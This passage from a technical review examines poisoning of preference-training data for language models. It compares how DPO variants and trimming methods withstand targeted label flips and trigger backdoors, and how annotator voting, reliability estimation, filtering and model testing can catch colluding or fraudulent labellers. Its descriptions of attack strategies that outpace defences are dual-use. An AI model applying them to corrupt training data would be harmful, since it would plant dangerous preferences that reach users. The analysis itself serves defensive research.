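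Under attack, rDPO was given the true flip rate ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) and Trim-K was given the true budget. Without an attack, both settings were zero, which reduces both methods to plain DPO. "Regularised" methods add a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
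| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

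rDPO did what its designers promised under random flips, cutting DPO's error by three quarters. With the same setting and the same number of flips, it ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO when the flips were targeted. The random-flip scores are averages over ten runs, while each of the other attacks is a single run. Still, the gap is far too large for ordinary variation to explain, since DPO's score under random flips had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

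The attacker's target was 40.3 units from the clean policy's parameters. The attack moved DPO 30.7 units from the clean policy and moved rDPO and Dr. DPO 54 to 58 units, further than the target itself. This is expected for rDPO, because at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it multiplies every label's push by 2.5. A high $\varepsilon$ makes rDPO useful against heavy noise but dangerous under this attack. A developer who assumed a flip rate of only 3% would presumably get results close to plain DPO's in every column.

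### Direction and confidence

Dr. DPO also did worse than DPO under random flips, although it had the best accuracy and win rates when its designers tested it with random flips. Much of the difference is probably due to the different measures used. Dr. DPO tends to turn a modest majority into near-certainty. This doesn't lower accuracy if the model prefers the right answer, but it does increase the distance from the clean policy. Some of the 1.079 and 1.066 may likewise reflect greater confidence in the attacker's preferences, with few extra preferences reversed.

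For a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped labels more often on pairs with a certain feature unrelated to the true preference, as a biased annotator might. They measured the overall error in the fitted parameters separately from the angle between the fitted and true parameters. In a linear model without a reference offset, only the angle affects which of two answers the model prefers.

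When the features had skewed distributions, rDPO reduced the average relative error from 0.67 to 0.56. But the angle stayed at 34 degrees for both DPO and rDPO, compared with 9 degrees when the labels were correct. rDPO corrected the strength of the model's preferences but not the preferences themselves. The paper's own method, RW-DPO, which learns a separate reliability weight for each label, reduced the angle only to 32 degrees. With 40% of labels flipped, every method without access to the correct labels was off by about 58 degrees or more.

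The simulated flips come from a bias, not from an attacker with a target. But they consistently push the model in the wrong direction, as an attacker's flips would, and rDPO's correction doesn't remove that effect. Greater confidence in a wrong preference is also harmful in itself, because a model that samples its answers will then give the wrong answer more often.

### Trimming under a targeted attack

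Trim-K's best result, an error of 0.018 under top-impact flips, comes from an attack that suits it. Trim-K removed all 48,000 flipped pairs and nothing else, so the remaining error comes only from having less data. It scored the same 0.018 when Yang and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned data with the same budget.

The targeted attacker flipped different pairs, and Trim-K removed only 20,232 of the 48,000. The other 27,768 pairs it removed had honest labels. The flipped share of the remaining data was still 25%, and the policy ended up further from the clean one than with plain DPO (0.335 against 0.289). Soft-Trim-K also did worse than DPO. This attacker wasn't trying to evade the defence. Someone who knew that a developer used Trim-K could avoid flipping the highest-scoring pairs, but Yang and colleagues didn't report an attack designed to do this.

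Adding the pull towards the reference model lowered Trim-K's score sharply, to 0.118. But regularised DPO, which has the pull but no trimming, reached 0.130. The pull therefore accounts for about 93% of the improvement over plain DPO, and trimming for the rest.

That remaining benefit seems real. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of pairs at random instead of the highest-scoring ones. Under targeted flips, this made the score 0.009 worse on average, and removing the highest-scoring pairs was better in all ten trials. Removing random pairs was better by 0.009 on clean data and by 0.004 under random flips. Trimming by score gives some protection against these two attacks but makes results slightly worse when there is no attack.

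### Defences that barely move

WDPO and KLDPO have the lowest scores under targeted flips, but this may not be evidence that training against distribution shift works. Their scores stay between 0.089 and 0.107 whether or not anyone has flipped a label. A model that ignored the preference data and stayed at the reference would also get the same score in every column.

WDPO and KLDPO seem to resist the attacker mainly by learning little from any labels, honest or flipped. Their settings make this explanation likely. Near the starting point, WDPO's penalty for moving is ten times as strong as the pull in the regularised methods. KLDPO, at the temperature used here, gives so much weight to badly fitted pairs that it learns only weak preferences.

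The choice of target also favours methods that stay close to the reference model. Because the target mirrors the clean policy, the reference model lies exactly halfway between them, about 20.2 units from each. Regularised Trim-K finished 21.2 units from the clean policy and regularised Soft-Trim-K 21.5, so by this measure the developer would have done slightly better by skipping preference training. Yang and colleagues don't give the reference model's own KL score, but judging by the WDPO and KLDPO results, it is probably around 0.1, close to the best scores in the targeted column.

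Staying near the reference model is still a sensible response to data this badly poisoned, but its value depends on that model. Here the researchers had trained it on the same pairs with a separate ranking loss, apparently using the honest labels, so it already reflected some of the preferences that the attacker was trying to reverse. Staying near a reference model that had learned no preference on a topic, or a bad one, would help less.

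### Smaller attacks

The 30% budget is extreme, and Yang and colleagues present it as a stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. To test smaller attacks, they took 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets and flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels, with three runs for each setting. The reference model in these runs did not favor either answer in a pair. The scores below come only from comparing the two answers in each held-out pair, so they are not on the same scale as the earlier scores.

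| Dataset | Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | DPO | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.126 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Regularised Trim-K | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| HH-RLHF | Trim-K | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.104 | 0.150 |
| HH-RLHF | Regularised Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
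| UltraFeedback | DPO | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | Trim-K | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| UltraFeedback | Regularised Trim-K | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

At 5%, regularised Trim-K produced policies two to nearly three times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO did. At 10%, it was still worse on two of the datasets and about even on the third. It was clearly better only at 20% and above. Regularised DPO without trimming scored within 0.004 of regularised Trim-K throughout, and unregularised Trim-K never beat undefended DPO.

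Most published attacks on language models poison 5% of the data or less, so the left-hand columns matter most for developers. But they don't show that plain DPO is safe at that level, because the 5% attack was only the first part of a 30% attack meant to reverse everything the model had learned. It cancelled only about a third of the honest pull at the target. An attacker with 300 flips would choose a narrower goal. The search could also waste flips, because it ranks pairs by the absolute strength of their alignment with the remaining goal and can select one that pushes the wrong way.

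rDPO and Dr. DPO were not part of this sweep. Their large failures under targeted flips come from a single attack at a single budget.

### Guessing the budget wrong

A developer has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels an attacker has flipped. On the 160,000 clean pairs, trimming 48,000 of them lowered performance by 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K, well below the 0.069 drop with the regularised methods.

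Yang and colleagues then fixed the attack at 20% on the three smaller datasets and varied the assumed budget $K$ from 0 to 32%. With the pull, $K$ hardly mattered, and regularised Trim-K scored between 0.063 and 0.064 on HH-RLHF at every setting. Without the pull, a larger $K$ generally made things worse, and Trim-K's score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%. The guarantee in this experiment covers only assumed budgets of at least 20%, so without the pull, the guaranteed settings were generally further from the clean policy than the others.

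$K$ was also chosen separately for each method by comparing the result with the clean policy on 500 held-out pairs. In eight of nine runs, Trim-K did best when it removed nothing. A real developer couldn't choose $K$ this way because it requires the clean policy, which the attack has made unavailable.

### A small nonlinear model

Yang and colleagues also tested a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units on top of 32 frozen features. It has 272 adjustable parameters, fewer than the linear model, but its hidden-layer features change during training. At a 30% targeted attack, averaged over three runs, DPO scored 0.213 and Trim-K 0.297. Regularised DPO scored 0.141 and regularised Trim-K 0.115, so adding trimming to regularisation helped more here (about 19%) than in the linear case.

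Because the effect of a flip now changes during training, the researchers also recomputed the scores every 500 steps. This improved regularised Trim-K slightly further, to 0.106, but the unregularised methods still did worse than DPO. At 5%, the pattern again differed, with the regularised methods doing worse than DPO and unregularised trimming doing slightly better. The experiment suggests that the main results don't depend on a strictly linear model, but a network with eight hidden units is much simpler than a language model, and the experiment didn't include rDPO or Dr. DPO.

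### PoisonBench and the trigger attack

Fu and colleagues compared five losses on a full language model, Llama-2-7b, using PoisonBench's alignment-deterioration attack, this time on HH-RLHF. The losses were DPO, IPO and rDPO, plus SimPO, which works without a reference model, and SLiC-HF, which stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough.

Attack success is how many points the model's quality score falls when the prompt contains the trigger, compared with a model trained on clean data with the same loss. The stealth score is 100 minus the change on prompts without the trigger, so a low value means the poisoning also affects ordinary prompts.

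| Loss | Success, helpfulness | Success, harmlessness | Average success | Average stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 93.50 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 95.09 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 95.36 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 95.66 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 88.39 |

Although rDPO was designed for noisy data, it appears to have made almost no difference against the attack. Fu and colleagues write that it is more vulnerable than DPO, but their average for rDPO is 1.4 points lower, and it was more vulnerable only on helpfulness, by half a point. The lack of improvement is unsurprising with a trigger, because every training pair that contains the trigger has its answers swapped, which leaves no correctly labeled majority on those prompts for a noise correction to restore.

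IPO did best, with about a quarter less damage than DPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that it helps by overfitting less, which would match the linear experiments, where methods that learned weaker preferences were harder to steer. But IPO also had the lowest stealth score. On helpfulness, its answers to ordinary prompts changed by 21 points after poisoning, compared with 12 for DPO. A developer would be more likely to notice the poisoning, but if they didn't, it would affect users who never typed the trigger. Attack success is measured relative to a clean model trained with the same loss, so when a loss teaches the model less, there is less for poisoning to undo.

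Because this attack is data injection, the results say little about someone who can only flip labels.

### Flipping the clearest labels

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) ran the closest thing to a pure label-flipping test on a full language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to continue short pieces of text and used classifiers to score the emotion in each continuation, with fear counting for 80% of the reward and anger for 20%. Each preference pair contained the best and worst of eight continuations. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and measured accuracy on test pairs with unflipped labels.

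Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels grew. rDPO did best under random flips. When the attacker flipped the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO, which Jian and Yang propose, did best at higher ones.

This ordering fits the theory that giving less weight to labels the model fits poorly helps only while flipped labels are too few to shape what the model learns. Luo and colleagues saw the benefit in simulations where 5 to 10% of labels were wrong, all on clear-cut pairs. RW-DPO's angle error was 5.3 degrees, compared with 8.6 for DPO and 8.4 for rDPO, and was close to the 4.5 degrees achieved with correct labels.

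The version of TPO in the poisoning test is almost the same as cDPO. Its loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{TPO}}(z) = \ell(z) + \rho\,\max(z, 0),$$

which penalises confidence in the recorded label just as cDPO does with $\varepsilon = \rho$, but leaves the loss unchanged when the model disagrees with the label. On the cleaning-products topic with 30 of 50 labels flipped, $\rho = 0.2$ would leave the model exactly undecided, where DPO would give the warning a probability of 40%. It would be just as undecided if 30 honest annotators out of 50 had preferred the warning.

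None of these attack experiments includes cDPO itself, although the algebra suggests that it limits the damage from a flipped majority. Its weakness under ordinary noise is better documented. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 10 to 30% random flips and compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on correct labels. The model trained on flipped labels won 45% of the time with rDPO, 41% with DPO and 37% with cDPO. rDPO therefore copes better than cDPO with honest mistakes, but it may well be the worse choice under attack.

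Jian and Yang's test also has limits. Their attacker tries to make the model worse in general rather than on a particular topic. The researchers tuned each method on clean validation data, which requires trusted labels. They let rDPO assume a flip rate of at most 20%, which was too low for the heaviest attacks.

### What these experiments can't tell a developer

The biggest limitation is that Yang and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved on average, which is a poor guide to whether it has become dangerous on one topic. In the main test, they drew 98 of the 100 candidate answers for each prompt from a pool of answers to the whole training set. Most of them had nothing to do with the prompt, so the score partly reflects preferences between irrelevant texts.

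The features were also crude. In 35,256 of the 160,000 training pairs, the two answers had identical features, probably because the embedding model read only the first 256 tokens and a long prompt left no room for the answers. Flipping such a pair has no effect, and the targeted search ranks these pairs last. The attacker's 48,000 flips therefore covered about 38% of the pairs where a flip could have an effect, which makes the attack even more extreme than its 30% overall flip rate suggests.

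I would nonetheless put considerable weight on the reversal in rDPO's performance.

The algebra predicts that the correction leaves a consistent bias in place, and Luo and colleagues' simulation independently shows this. The effect is large, but there is much less evidence about its size in a language model or at the attack budgets a real annotator would have.

### The experiment that would settle it

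In a decisive test, researchers would train a full language model on a real preference dataset in which one topic makes up a few per cent of the pairs. The attacker would only flip labels, and only on that topic. The researchers would vary the flipped share of the topic's labels from none to all, and compare each attack with the same number of random flips across the whole dataset. They would train with DPO, rDPO at several assumed flip rates, cDPO, IPO, Dr. DPO and regularised DPO, and include the reference model as a baseline to identify methods that resist the attack only because they learn little. Over several runs, they would mainly measure how often the model gives the harmful answer to new prompts on the topic, but also its quality on everything else.

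If noise correction protects against an attacker, rDPO or Dr. DPO should keep the model safe at flip rates where plain DPO fails. If the critics are right, both should help while fewer than half of the topic's labels are flipped and do harm once more than half are. What the model learns from other topics could move that threshold above one half, but nobody has measured by how much.

Researchers could run such a test by switching to a robust loss and repeating the label-only attack that Pathmanathan and colleagues ran on a 7-billion-parameter model. This would require little else besides computing time.

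## The case for protecting the data instead of the loss

An attacker who flips most of the labels on a topic can leave a dataset that honest annotators could also have produced, so no loss can undo the attack from the labels alone. Developers can look for the missing information by asking more people about each pair, recording who supplied each label, comparing labels with judgements they trust, and testing the finished model. Some of these measures protect much less than they seem to if the attacker knows about them.

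### Several labels for each pair

Suppose three or five people label every pair and training uses the majority's choice. Honest annotators err independently with probability $e$, and an attacker always votes for the wrong answer. A lone attacker wins a three-way vote if at least one of the two honest annotators errs, and a five-way vote if at least two of the four do:

$$P_3 = 1-(1-e)^2, \qquad P_5 = 1-(1-e)^4-4e(1-e)^3.$$

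The table gives the chance that the final label is wrong. The 17% row uses the error rate implied by 72% agreement between annotators.

| Honest error rate | Labels per pair | No attacker | One attacker | Two colluding attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 17% | 3 | 8% | 31% | 100% |
| 17% | 5 | 4% | 14% | 43% |
| 40% | 3 | 35% | 64% | 100% |
| 40% | 5 | 32% | 52% | 78% |

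When each pair gets only one label, an attacker decides the label for every pair they work on. Majority voting stops a lone attacker on clear cases such as the cleaning-products topic, where honest annotators always prefer the warning. On contested pairs, a lone attacker still causes the wrong label to win more than half the time, even in a five-way vote.

If colluders can arrange to label the same pairs, repeated labelling lets them succeed with a smaller share of the work. When three people label each pair, two who agree in advance can decide the result. To reverse the model's preference on cleaning products, colluders must win 26 pairs. With one label per pair, that takes 26 of the topic's 50 labels, or 52%. With three labels per pair, it takes 52 of 150 (35%), and with five, 78 of 250 (31%). The developer pays for all the extra labels.

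Random assignment prevents this. If honest annotators make no mistakes and colluders supply 10% of the labels, the colluders hold a majority on only 2.8% of pairs with three labels each, and on 0.9% with five. If they supply 30%, they decide 22% of pairs with three labels and 16% with five. Above half, majority voting increases their influence, so colluders who supply 60% of the labels decide 65% of pairs with three labels and 68% with five.

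Several fake accounts run by one person have the same effect as colluding annotators. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates collusion as a group that always gives the same label, and adds such workers until they supply half of all labels. Its corrected vote beat plain majority voting by a wider margin when the added workers colluded than when they answered at random.

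Collecting three or five labels per pair also means that the same budget covers only a third or a fifth as many pairs. Training on many similar pairs already works somewhat like a vote, so a developer with a fixed budget may gain little from repetition alone. The extra labels are more useful if the developer also records who gave them.

### Who supplied each label

When few people annotate a dataset, each of them has a lot of influence over it. One open safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs came from only 70 annotators, so four of them would supply nearly 6% of it on average.

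A developer can limit how many labels one person supplies on each topic. With a limit of five, the 26 flips on cleaning products would take at least six people to make, and the 52 votes needed under three-way voting would take at least eleven. The limit requires no extra labels, but it works only for topics the developer has defined narrowly enough. A limit of 50 labels on "household advice" would let one person label every pair about cleaning products.

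The limit also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Outlier, Scale AI's labelling platform, checks workers' photo ID, phone number and location. Even so, AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts. The buyers want access to paid work, but an attacker could use such accounts to pose as several independent annotators.

Records of who supplied each label are useful even if they don't prevent an attack. If a developer later catches an annotator flipping labels, the developer can use them to remove everything that person submitted and retrain.

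Developers can also stop annotators from changing prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking prompts for tampering, since their attacks needed far more poisoned data without a trigger than with one. But checking prompts doesn't prevent an attack on a single topic, because an attacker can flip that topic's labels without changing any text.

### Estimating who is reliable

If several people label each pair, a developer can estimate how often each of them is wrong. The usual method, the Dawid-Skene model, starts from the majority labels and estimates each annotator's error rate against them. It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. With two possible answers and equal error rates in both directions, annotator $i$'s vote has the weight

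$$w_i = \log\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

The weight is 1.6 at an error rate of 17%, zero at 50%, and $-1.6$ at 83%. Someone who reverses every label is therefore no threat if the estimated error rate is accurate, because the method reverses their votes back.

Simulations support protecting the data when attackers mislabel every item. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of twelve simulated annotators were adversarial. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 88.1% for a simpler reliability-weighted vote and 87.3% for majority voting. *STABLEVAL* (2026) also found that Dawid-Skene had the lowest error with up to 40% adversarial annotators, while majority voting got much worse.

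Weighting workers' votes does not always improve accuracy. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. Its two best probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of workers were adversarial, though their results varied more from run to run. A weighted majority vote became less accurate than a plain one at around 30%.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumptions these methods depend on. Honest annotators must do better than chance, and their errors must be independent once the true label is fixed. The paper also assumes that attackers can see the items but not the honest annotators' answers. Shared tastes break the independence assumption, since many honest annotators may prefer a longer answer.

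An attacker who lies about only one topic is a more serious problem. Suppose that topic makes up 5% of the items they label, and they label the rest as honestly as anyone. Their overall error rate rises only from 17% to 20%, and their vote keeps 86% of the weight of an honest one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes the same weakness without an attacker. When workers are experts on only one type of item, Dawid-Skene gives their labels high weight on the other type as well and does worse there than majority voting.

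Estimating each annotator's reliability separately by topic would expose the attacker's 83% error rate on the targeted topic. This requires enough labels from each annotator on that topic, and enough honest annotators labeling it to establish the right answers.

Excluding unreliable annotators can also change whose preferences the model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the removed people may have been careless. But this kind of filter could also remove honest people, and an attacker who answers consistently would pass it.

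### Comparison with a trusted judgement

A developer can use a small set of verified labels to resolve questions that can't be resolved from the crowd's labels alone. How well this works depends mostly on which pairs the developer checks.

If experts relabel 20 random pairs from the 1,000 in the cleaning-products example, there is a 54% chance that they miss all 30 flips. With 100 pairs the chance falls to 4%, but the experts would find only three flips on average, which wouldn't stand out in a dataset where 17% of ordinary labels are wrong. If they instead checked 10 pairs on cleaning products, they would find six flips on average, compared with about two errors on an ordinary topic. Checking topic by topic therefore makes sense, starting where a wrong answer would do the most harm. An attacker can still succeed on a topic that nobody checks.

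Checking annotators' labels against experts' labels is a limited way to detect deliberate flips, because experts also disagree with honest annotators. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and at that rate an honest worker would fail more than a third of the checks. Using only clear-cut pairs reduces these false alarms, but the checks then provide little information about labels on contested subjects.

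An earlier reward model can check every pair with little compute. The clean reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments agreed with about 74% of human labels. If a similar model checked the 1,000 pairs and were equally accurate on all of them, it would flag about 252 honest labels and 22 of the 30 flipped ones, so only 8% of the flagged labels would be attacks. The topic as a whole would look much more suspicious, because the model would disagree with 55% of the labels there, compared with 26% elsewhere. A developer would learn more by comparing disagreement rates between topics and annotators than by deleting every flagged pair.

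This assumes that nobody poisoned the earlier model. If that model had already learned the attacker's preference on cleaning products, about two thirds of the labels it flagged there would be honest. Deleting all the flagged labels would raise the flipped share of the topic's remaining labels from 60% to 81%. The developer might not notice the problem from ordinary accuracy tests.

An AI judge from another developer is more independent. Pathmanathan and colleagues found GPT-4's harm ratings consistent with those of a clean reward model. But it is easy to judge whether an answer is generally harmful. On questions of taste, such as which detergent to recommend, a judge has no correct answer to compare with. Its own preferences may also come from labels supplied by the same data firm, or even the same people.

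If the judge's opinion always overrides the annotators', the developer is no longer training on human preferences. It is safer to have a trusted person review the pairs on which the judge and the annotators disagree.

### Filtering out suspicious pairs

Filters use the data itself to look for bad labels, so they need no extra annotation. They work best when poisoned pairs differ visibly from honest ones, but in preference data the two often look alike.

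Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters from image classification on models trained with 5% poisoned data. Spectral filtering looks for examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in a network's last layer, but the poisoned pairs did not stand out there. Clustering the gradients produced some groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs, but each group contained only one to five examples.

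Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss also missed most of the poison. The trained model had probably learned the poisoned pairs well, so their loss was low. Consistent with this, removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison that the attacker had selected for its large margins, but it did little against poison selected at random or by gradient direction. Even where it caught 60%, the remaining poison made up 2% of the original dataset, at least twice what a selected attack needed.

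Other researchers report similar difficulties. Wang and colleagues tried only a basic loss-based filter against their length attack and called defence a challenging open problem. Researchers who tested several leading defences on poisoned reward models found that they did not protect consistently, and recommended spreading the labelling over many annotators and taking majority votes instead. Baumgärtner and colleagues found poisoned preferences hard to detect. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened their attack, because the language model had less chance to learn the planted text before the reward model began to favour it. Separate data helps against injected answers, but it doesn't correct a reward model that has learned from flipped labels.

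The most promising results come from using Hölder-DPO as a filter. The method, from Fujisawa and colleagues, trains a model, estimates how many labels are wrong, and flags that many pairs, starting with those whose labels are least likely under the model. On film reviews with 40% random flips, most of the pairs flagged at the default setting ($\gamma=2$) had been flipped, but they included only about 55% of all flips. Removing them would reduce the share of wrong labels from 40% to 24%. A more aggressive setting ($\gamma=6$) found about 86% of the flips, but 17% of the labels it flagged had not been flipped.

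On the original HH-RLHF data, removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every loss tested. Both DPO and Dr. DPO did better on the cleaned data than Hölder-DPO did on the original data. This is good evidence that cleaning a dataset can help more than switching to a robust loss. But many of the flagged pairs involved requests that a model should refuse, where both answers gave the requested information. Deleting them may remove labels on the subjects where safety matters most.

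The filter is less promising against chosen flips, because Hölder-DPO tends to learn whatever most labels on a topic favour. With 30 of the 50 cleaning-products labels flipped, it would probably flag the 20 honest ones. If the developer removed them all, only the attacker's labels would remain on that topic, and plain DPO would push towards the dangerous answer without limit.

*SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reward model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It then finds preference labels that have an unusual effect on safety-related features. A reviewer can see which concept a group of labels is changing, but still has to recognise that the change is wrong.

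### Testing the finished model

Testing the trained model can reveal an attack wherever in the process it happened. It is the only measure here that works against a malicious training platform, which can flip labels after the annotator checks are finished.

The experiments in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* show that an overall score may reveal little. The platform flipped labels only on pairs containing hate speech, which made up a quarter of the dataset's 6,192 pairs.

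| Share of hate-speech labels flipped | Share of all labels flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

A developer could easily mistake a drop of one or two points for ordinary variation between runs. Yet the poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores to texts from the targeted categories, and the language models trained on those scores shifted too. The models were small, but models of any size should have the same problem if a test averages over many subjects.

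Testing the right topic is much more effective than testing topics at random. If a poisoned model gives the dangerous answer to 60% of questions about cleaning products, a tester who asks five such questions has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. But if a tester spreads 1,000 questions at random over 10,000 topics, the chance that any of them concerns cleaning products is below 10%. Developers can narrow the search by comparing the model before and after preference training and examining the topics where its answers changed most. Many of those changes will be intended, so someone still has to review the changed answers.

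Triggers are harder to find because testers can't try every phrase. Fu and colleagues found that a backdoor can also respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data. This gives testers more phrases that might expose the backdoor, but it also means that removing one known trigger may not remove the behaviour.

### What has gone wrong in practice

Public reports from labelling work mostly concern people who wanted to be paid without doing the job. The technology site Futurism describes internal documents about a Scale AI project for Google, dating from March 2023 to April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT, and in many cases still got paid. The reported motive for this fraud was money, and there was no sign that anyone was trying to steer Google's models. Gibberish and careless answers behave more like random errors than a targeted attack does,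 so noise-correcting losses have a better chance against them.

OpenAI had a similar problem. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their training work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had completed evaluation tasks with AI, although internal rules banned tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. This kind of fraud can pass some quality checks. An annotator who copies a chatbot's judgements will agree well with an AI judge, and several annotators who use the same chatbot will agree with each other. Their votes then count as independent evidence even though they all repeat the chatbot's opinion.

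Annotators can also make honest errors because of time pressure, inadequate training or unclear evaluation standards. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists all three among the working conditions of US data workers.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI kept client instructions and training materials in public Google Docs, some of which anyone with the link could edit. The article does not describe a known attack, but altered labelling instructions could mislead every honest annotator on a project in the same way. Neither majority voting nor a limit per person would help.

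Some firms now combine screening with review. A worker interviewed in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI, had to accept a background check and install monitoring software to work for the data company Mercor. Workers later in the process reviewed the results. Managers never told her whose model she was training. That secrecy would make it harder for an attacker to select the most influential pairs, which differ between models, but it wouldn't prevent them from flipping every label on a subject.

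User ratings lack most of these protections. The rating attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needed only one ordinary user, though it was a research demonstration and not an attack on a public product. Users normally rate only their own conversations, so nobody else rates them unless the developer pays for a second rating. Mercor's workers have done similar work, evaluating conversations between chatbots and real users. Collecting independent ratings like these and limiting how much any one account can contribute would make the attack harder.

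Stronger identity checks and monitoring burden honest workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier's data collection in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had made no finding of wrongdoing by early November. Limits per topic, random assignment and targeted expert checks need a reliable link between labels and accounts, but don't require a company to watch workers' screens.
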